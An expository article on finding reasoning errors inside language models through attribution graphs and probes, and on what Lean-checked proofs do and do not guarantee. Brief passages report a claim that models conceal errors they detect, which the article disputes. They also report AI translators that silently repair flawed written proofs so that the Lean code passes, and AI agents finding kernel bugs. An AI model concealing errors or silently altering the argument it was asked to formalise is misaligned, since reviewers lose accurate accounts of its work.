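A single neuron usually takes part in many unrelated functions, which makes it hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for part of the network. It has 30 million *features*, only a few of which are active at a time, and researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. They then draw an attribution graph, whose arrows show how strongly the words of the prompt influenced particular features, and how those features influenced each other and the output.

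Because the graph describes the substitute, conclusions drawn from it about the original model are hypotheses. Lindsey and colleagues test them by changing features in the original and observing the effects. In one text, the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of a journal whose first volume appeared in 1960. This amounts to adding 36 to 1959, and the model used the same "6 plus 9" feature as before. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

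Anthropic's researchers got satisfying insight from the method for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In a summary for general readers, Anthropic adds that the method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that the work takes a few hours.

### Telling right steps from wrong ones

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, automated part of this work for Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. Their procedure has four stages:

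1. They replaced parts of the network with interpretable substitutes, which they trained to give nearly the same outputs for the same inputs. Each has 131,072 features, of which at most 128 are active at once.
2. For every written step, they traced influence backwards from the model's output to the features and words behind it, which produced an attribution graph.
3. They removed the less influential parts of the graph and summarised the rest in a list of measurements, such as the number of active features, their strength, the density of the connections and the model's certainty about its next token.
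4. They trained a classifier to predict from these measurements whether the step was correct.

The main measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen wrong step a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. The last column of the table shows how many correct steps the classifier flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the wrong ones.

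| Task | AUROC, graph classifier | AUROC, best alternative | Correct steps flagged by the graph classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical expressions | 75.9% | 58.8% | 79.2% |
| Arithmetic expressions | 92.5% | 76.5% | 37.1% |
| GSM8K | 70.2% | 62.6% | 79.6% |

The alternatives used the model's output probabilities or simpler measures of its internal activity. The comparison doesn't include a verifier that reads the steps, so it doesn't show whether examining internal activity works better than reading the steps.

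False alarms are a serious problem on GSM8K, where only 6.6% of steps were wrong. At the 95% threshold, the classifier would catch about 63 errors in 1,000 steps and flag about 744 correct steps, or about twelve false alarms for each error caught. Only 1.2% of steps had arithmetic errors, so even the lower false-alarm rate in that row means about 32 false alarms for each one caught.

The patterns also differ between tasks. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored 57.0% on GSM8K, worse than the best alternative. A classifier trained on all three tasks together scored 90.5% on arithmetic and 70.6% on GSM8K, so one classifier can learn several kinds of pattern if it has labelled errors of each kind.

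Zhao and colleagues also compared graphs from just before a step with graphs from the end of it. They report a clear and consistent advantage for the later graphs, but these did better on only five of the nine measures. On arithmetic, AUROC rose from 86.0% before the step to 92.5% after it. On GSM8K, it was 70.3% before and 70.2% after. The later graph should help a classifier that depends on traces of the faulty calculation, so the GSM8K result suggests that the classifier there mainly recognises places where a mistake is likely.

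### Correcting an error from inside

The classifier only outputs "correct" or "incorrect", but a person can examine the graph it classified. Zhao and colleagues did this after the model miscalculated 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). The model correctly wrote 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied 7 by 14 and added 7, which gave 105. The classifier flagged the multiplication. In the graph, the researchers found an unusually active feature associated with multiplying, and they ran the model again with that feature set to zero at the point of failure. The model then wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and 7 × 21 = 147, which is correct.

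Strengthening a multiplication feature corrected another error. For −(5 + 4 × 9), the model had reached 41 inside the brackets and then calculated −1 − 41 = −42. With the feature strengthened, it wrote −1 × 41 = −41.

These experiments are better evidence about causes than the AUROC figures, because changing the feature changed the step. But people diagnosed the errors. They suppressed multiplication in one case and strengthened it in the other, and to choose between the two they had to know what the next step should have been. The classifier uses only summary measurements, not the features' meanings. Zhao and colleagues describe the corrections as a proof of concept and give no success rate over a larger set of errors.

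The first correction also doesn't explain why the multiplication feature was active too early. In Lindsey and colleagues' graph for (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 pushed Claude towards answering 9, while others, which responded to the type of expression, led it to use the 9 in a further calculation. A fault in the second kind of feature could make a model skip ahead to the multiplication, though nobody has shown that this happened in Llama.

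Zhao and colleagues say their method needs orders of magnitude more computation than ordinary verifiers, and they present it as a research tool. They tested only one model, so it is unknown whether larger models show similar patterns.

### Errors that are readable in advance

Some faults are present before the model writes anything. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a small, GPT-2-sized network entirely on artificial word problems. Each problem listed many related quantities, and the training solutions calculated only the ones needed for the answer. For example, if X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, a solution for Y should leave out E.

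The researchers then used probes on the model after the question, but before its first written step, to read which quantities it was treating as necessary. When the model later calculated a quantity it didn't need, the probe had already marked that quantity as necessary in 51% to 84% of cases, depending on the test. The probe's error rate over all quantities was at most about 10%.

However, those solutions reached the right answer and only contained an unnecessary step. For wrong answers, Ye, Xu and colleagues probed the network between steps. They examined cases where the first quantity the model got wrong was one that wasn't yet ready to be calculated or wasn't needed. In roughly 40% to 60% of these cases, the probe indicated that the quantity was both ready and needed. This comes closer to an explanation than a signal that something is wrong, because it identifies a mistaken plan. But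 the researchers could define "ready" and "needed" exactly only because they had generated the problems themselves, and they don't explain how the mistaken plan arose.

Probes on ordinary models mostly predict whether an answer will be wrong. Three studies from 2026 find that much of the signal appears early. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, prediction of mathematical errors was close to its best after about 5% of the reasoning. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues made predictions before the model had written any tokens. When one model reasoned at greater length, AUROC fell from 78% to 64%, while the model's accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%. A prediction made before the model starts writing can't identify a particular mistake. It reflects how hard the problem is for that model, which is useful for deciding whether to send the problem to a stronger one.

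In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) tried to rule out difficulty as the whole explanation by comparing right and wrong solutions by the same model to the same problem. Their probe generally gave the wrong solutions higher error scores. After only the first step, it reached an AUROC of 79%, compared with 59% for a classifier that used the words of that step. These results show that an outside program can learn to predict failure from the network's activity. They don't establish Yuan and colleagues' conclusion that models detect their own errors and conceal them.

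The researchers also tried to use the signal to correct mistakes. Shifting the network's activity away from the direction associated with errors raised accuracy by at most 4 percentage points. Letting the probe choose among 12 solutions gave a small model 62% accuracy, compared with 75% for taking the most common answer. Asking for a second attempt made results slightly worse, and blending in activity from correct solutions reduced accuracy to zero in one test. They concluded that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal". One variant did raise a model's accuracy from 33% to 47%, but the percentages in that test would fit a sample of only 15 problems, so it is weak evidence either way.

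### From a wrong answer to a wrong step

A probe that predicts a wrong answer may still not help find the faulty step. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tested this on two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*. Like Du and colleagues, they had each model continue its solutions from many points, but they did so to see whether a failed solution could still have reached the right answer. In some failed solutions, the model could not have reached it even from the start. In others it could have recovered until the end, and in the rest it could have recovered until one particular step, after which almost every continuation failed.

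The main probe detected errors with an AUROC of 81%. A classifier given eleven simple properties of the text, such as sentence length and the frequency of backtracking, reached 77% to 78%, so most of what the probe picked up was available from the text alone. With the larger model, the probe missed 81% of the failures that depended on a single step.

Subhnil and colleagues trained another probe to locate that step in the smaller model's solutions, using examples where they had identified it. The decisive step usually came about 70% of the way through, so they compared the probe with a rule that always picks the same relative position. The probe didn't beat the rule in any of ten runs. An average of several probes did beat it in one version of the test, so the network's activity may contain some information about the step's location. The labels were also noisy because they came from a small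 number of continuations.

The decisive step in that study is not necessarily the first mathematical mistake, since a model may still correct that mistake. In *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, Alvarez and Baheri (2026) located the first mistake better than earlier probes did, as long as the model and the type of problem stayed the same. The version of their method that works without labelled solutions did not transfer reliably to other models or types of problem.

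### How a carry goes wrong

For one narrow class of errors, researchers have used a model's internal computations to correct some mistakes as well as detect them. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, found that when a small model adds two three-digit numbers, probes can read both the first digit it is about to write and the correct one, each with over 90% accuracy. A difference between the two readings signals an error. Having the model redo the flagged steps in simple word problems corrected up to 11% of the wrong steps without making any correct steps wrong. But the difference doesn't explain why the model produced the wrong digit.

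Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, offer a reason, based on Qwen3-4B adding three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the answer from left to right, so it has to estimate each carry before it has written the digits to the right. Wen and colleagues propose that it estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential:

carry potential = (sum of the next column) ÷ 10 + (sum of the column after that) ÷ 100 + …

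The true carry is the potential rounded down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the ones to 11, so the potential for the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1. A small error in the model's estimate would not change that carry. But if the potential is 0.99, an estimate of 1.01 changes the carry from 0 to 1 and makes the digit one too high.

This account predicts which sums the model is likely to get wrong and whether the wrong digit will be too high or too low. The model's errors did cluster where the potential was close to a whole number. Wen and colleagues also used the internal signals to detect and correct such errors while the model was writing. The account therefore explains the errors as well as helping to detect them, although the source of the noise in the estimate is still partly conjecture.

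Much of the same pattern is visible in models' answers alone. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) used those answers to classify addition errors by leading models of 2025. Most errors came from misaligning the numbers or from mishandling a borderline carry, where a column adds up to 9 and the model carries, or adds up to 10 and it doesn't. These two kinds made up 62.9% of GPT-5's errors and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The internal study adds a reason for the borderline errors, so far tested only in a much smaller model.

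Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, found that the carry account doesn't fit even the multiplication errors of small Qwen models. In the columns on the right, a wrong digit usually had the same parity as the correct one (both odd or both even), which suggests that the network tracks parity more reliably than the digit itself. A theory of carrying also can't explain why a solver read 40 places on a bus as 50. That would require an account of how the network copies numbers from the text.

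## Does a computer-checked proof remove the problem?

A formal proof is the most explicit form of intermediate work available, because a computer checks every step. If the check succeeds, the proof is correct whether the model reasoned its way to it, remembered it or found it by trial and error. Faithfulness therefore matters less for formal proofs than for steps written in ordinary language.

The idea of a fully formal proof is about a century old. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a list of formal statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones. If "A" and "A implies B" are already on the list, "B" may come next. Nesterov knows of no mathematician who has submitted an article with proofs this strict. Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, makes comparably strict proofs practical because software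 fills in many of the small steps, and language models can now write the code.

### How Lean checks a proof

Suppose a Lean file defines a whole number *n* as odd if *n* = 2*k* + 1 for some whole number *k*. To prove that 3 is odd, the user supplies *k* = 1, and Lean checks that 3 = 2 × 1 + 1. If the user supplies *k* = 2, Lean rejects the proof and reports that 3 = 2 × 2 + 1 is false. In longer proofs, the user writes commands called tactics, which transform the goal until nothing remains to prove. Lean assembles a complete proof from these commands, and a small program called the kernel checks it. As long as the kernel works, it rejects any invalid proof that a faulty tactic produces.

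The error message in this example shows where the mistake is, but it doesn't explain why the user chose 2. Lean can also reject a proof only because the proof lacks detail, so a rejection doesn't show that the theorem is false.

The check excludes false steps, including ones that happen to lead to a right answer. In Jo's reading problem, the model turned −30 into 30 without a reason, and the kernel would reject that step. Such mistakes occur in research too. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. A sign error has since led to the retraction of three papers that had no Lean code, according to the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on the blog Xena.

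The kernel itself can have bugs. De Moura (2026), who created Lean, reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very effective at finding them. He describes four additional kernels that users can now run on the same proof. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it can't accept a contradiction, provided ordinary set theory has none. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that he has seen no AI agent try to exploit a kernel bug without being asked. A false proof is very unlikely to pass several independent checks.

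### What the checked statement means

The kernel checks that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is what the author meant. In Lean, dividing one whole number by another discards the remainder, so 130 ÷ 40 = 3. Someone formalising the bus problem carelessly could define the number of buses as 130 ÷ 40, and Lean would then accept a proof that the answer is 3, even though three buses would leave ten pupils without seats.

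In *ProofVMM*, Mickus and Petkevičius (2026) found the same trap in work on a real research problem. The seventh root of 12 appeared in the code as 12^(1/7). Lean treated 1/7 as a division of whole numbers, which gives 0, so the expression equalled 12⁰ = 1 instead of about 1.43. The code triggered no error message.

Definitions can go wrong in less visible ways. A sample on Lean's website defines a number as prime if it is greater than 1 and no number between 1 and itself divides it. The sample then proves that every number greater than 1 has a prime factor. Suppose a translator leaves out "greater than 1". There are no whole numbers between 1 and 1, so 1 now counts as prime, and this changes what can be proved:

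| Statement | Correct definition | Without "greater than 1" |
|---|---|---|
| Every number greater than 1 has a prime factor | True, but needs an argument | True, because 1 divides everything |
| The number 1 has a prime factor | False | True |
| Every number greater than 1 is a product of primes in only one way, apart from their order | True | False, since 6 = 2 × 3 = 1 × 2 × 3 |

With the faulty definition, Lean would accept a one-line proof of the first statement, although the proof has nothing to do with primes in the usual sense. It would also accept the second statement. A reader who looked only at the theorem and its proof would find no false step, because the fault is in the definition.

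The third statement shows that a bad definition can also make a theorem impossible to prove. Buzzard's post gives a similar example, a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem which states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *n* is at least 3. Lean's whole numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement but would reject any proof of it. A finished proof therefore rules out translations that make a theorem false, but not ones that make it easier or turn it into a different true statement.

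Someone who knows Lean can often quickly compare a short statement with the original. But some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement relies on around 5,600 lines of definitions outside Mathlib, Lean's expert-checked library of mathematics. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions carefully. He considers the successful proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

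A Lean file can also prove less than the paper it accompanies. OpenAI's October release included Lean code for 290 theorems, but in about 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. One of these papers announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper. Mickus and Petkevičius audited ten projects on faster ways to multiply large integers. Five were labeled "Proved", but two of those proofs covered only particular constants, not the general claim. One person did the audit, so others might judge some cases differently.

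Asking a language model to compare the statements helps only partly. Mickus and Petkevičius cite a test in which 17.9% of the statements that Gemini 3.8 Flash passed as correctly formalised were weaker than the originals. GPT-6 Sol never made this mistake, but it recognised only 52.4% of the correct statements. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes a larger failure. Meta announced that it had translated 26 textbooks into Lean, relying mainly on AI systems to check the meaning. Meta counted 56% of the target statements in one of the books as formalised, but a reader who examined that book could not find any without a fatal error.

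Lean can compare two formal statements by proving that each implies the other, but *Beyond Compilation* (2026) warns that this doesn't show that they make the same claim as the original text. Any two proved theorems imply each other in this sense, even 2 + 2 = 4 and Fermat's Last Theorem.

### When the written proof is different

Even if the formal statement is right, its Lean proof may not follow the written argument. This is the main concern of Bastounis and colleagues. They describe a common procedure in which an AI system receives a theorem already stated in Lean and a written proof, tries to translate the proof into Lean code, and revises the code until Lean accepts it. The procedure doesn't check whether the code follows the same reasoning as the written proof, so the system can succeed by repairing a mistake in the written proof or finding a different one.

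In one of their examples, the theorem is that *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The written proof incorrectly factorises *p*(*x*) as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and claims that neither factor is negative. At *x* = 0, this product is −1, while *p*(0) is 1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra Ultra to write this argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). If a pupil had submitted the written proof, a teacher who checked only whether the Lean code compiled would have missed both mistakes.

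Bastounis and colleagues' most prominent example is OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to the description of OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, a collection of Lean code, there are smooth starting conditions and smooth outside forces for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts for all time. The Lean code proves this theorem, as Bastounis and colleagues accept. They make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct, but they argue that the Lean proof doesn't establish its correctness, because the two proofs differ.

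One difference concerns an operation, *N*⁻¹, that reverses a derivative in a fixed direction. The written proof and the Lean code both limit the size of the result and its first *m* derivatives, but they use different numbers of derivatives of the original function *F*:

- Written proof: size of *N*⁻¹*F* up to *m* derivatives ≤ constant × size of *F* up to *m* + 4 derivatives
- Lean code: size of *N*⁻¹*F* up to *m* derivatives ≤ constant × size of *F* up to *m* + 5 derivatives

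The difference comes from how each proof sums the waves that make up the function. Each derivative of *F* with a known bound makes the high-frequency waves smaller by one power of the frequency. The *m* derivatives of the result use *m* powers, and reversing the derivative uses one more. The written proof therefore has (*m* + 4) − *m* − 1 = 3 powers left, enough to make the sum finite. The Lean proof keeps four, so it needs one more derivative at the start. Its estimate is valid but weaker, and it doesn't confirm the paper's.

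This mismatch may be harmless. *F* is smooth, so it has as many derivatives as either version requires, and the extra derivative would matter only if a later step depended on the exact number.

The other difference is larger. To limit a term involving pressure, the written proof cites a published theorem and gets a bound that depends on the size of the velocity. The Lean proof instead uses an easier result that requires an extra derivative, so its bound also depends on how quickly the velocity changes from place to place. The Lean bound is better in one respect, because it holds at every moment rather than only at almost every moment, as the written one does. But the Lean proof doesn't use the published theorem, so checking it could not reveal a mistake in how the paper applies that theorem.

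Bastounis and colleagues also print replies in which GPT-6 Astra Ultra agrees that the translations are unfaithful. Their prompts included this concern, so the model's agreement adds little evidence. The direct comparison of the formulas is much stronger evidence.

Mickus and Petkevičius, who cite this work, argue that if the main statement and its definitions are right, nobody needs to check the meaning of the lemmas (smaller results used along the way) that Lean has proved to know that the theorem is true. In Lean, for example, log(*x*/*x*) = 0 even when *x* is 0, because Lean assigns the value 0 to both 0/0 and log 0. Such a lemma looks strange, but it can't make a correctly stated theorem false. This is compatible with the criticism of OpenAI's proof, because the differences matter to people who want to learn from the paper or use one of its lemmas, even if they don't matter to someone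 who only wants to know whether the theorem is true.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can translate mathematical texts faithfully in every case. Suppose a text defines *n* as the smallest whole number for which some equation has no solution in whole numbers, sets *r* = 1/(*n* + 1), and states that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. If the equation is *x* + *y* = *n*, then *x* = *n* and *y* = 0 is always a solution, so no such *n* exists, and neither does *r*. But Lean's function for finding the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty. This gives *r* = 1, and Lean accepts the formula as a theorem about a number that the text failed to define.

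They prove that no program can determine in every such case whether *n* exists, even with a device that could tell whether any given program will ever stop. This rules out a translator that always answers and is always right. The proof doesn't show how often translators fail on ordinary texts, and a translator could also decline to answer or ask the author.

A more practical approach is to check each written step separately. *FaithSieve* (2026) proposes this and warns that a strong prover might establish a broader result and skip over a local error. In the cubic example, Lean could refute the step *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 = (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² by setting *x* = 0. This would locate the error in the written proof, provided that the translator copied the step without repairing it. *KAPPA* (2026) uses Lean to examine proofs in statistics papers and records whether each fault comes from the paper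 or from its Lean version. It also lists any results that a proof relies on without proving them.

### A proof too long to learn from

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis avoids most of these problems. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, developed it with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is closely related to the distribution of prime numbers. It states that every input where the function equals zero has real part 1/2, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on. Mathlib already contained this statement, which explicitly excludes the input 1, where the zeta function has no value but Lean has to assign one.

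A day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and the proof as correct. Two programs had confirmed that the theorem was exactly Mathlib's version, and several kernels had accepted the proof, one in 28 minutes and another in just over 3. Sutherland lists these checks in detail in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

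A person would need far longer. The proof had about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. The Chinese-language article *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026) reports that only one of the files contained comments. The final argument made up just 6.6% of the whole, and the rest built up the mathematics it relied on. Volunteers removed everything that the final theorem didn't use, but this shortened the code by only about 8%, and the shorter version never compiled.

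There was no ordinary paper to read instead. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports Alpöge's explanation that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Torres also cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who expects distilling the ideas to take years.

Anthropic researchers and Claude then rewrote the proof, and by 25 November their version had about 76,000 lines. Jay estimates that this equals fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics. He assumes the same number of lines per page as in the original, so the estimate may be too low if the compact code fits more mathematics into each line. The researchers also released a version meant to be easier for people to read, with a clearer structure and explanations, but its code is about four times as long.

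*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a guide in the style of ordinary number theory, written with the help of three AI systems. The 265-page draft of 22 November shows how the Riemann hypothesis follows from one main inequality. It reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses but proves none of them outright, so a reader can't yet follow the whole argument without the Lean code.
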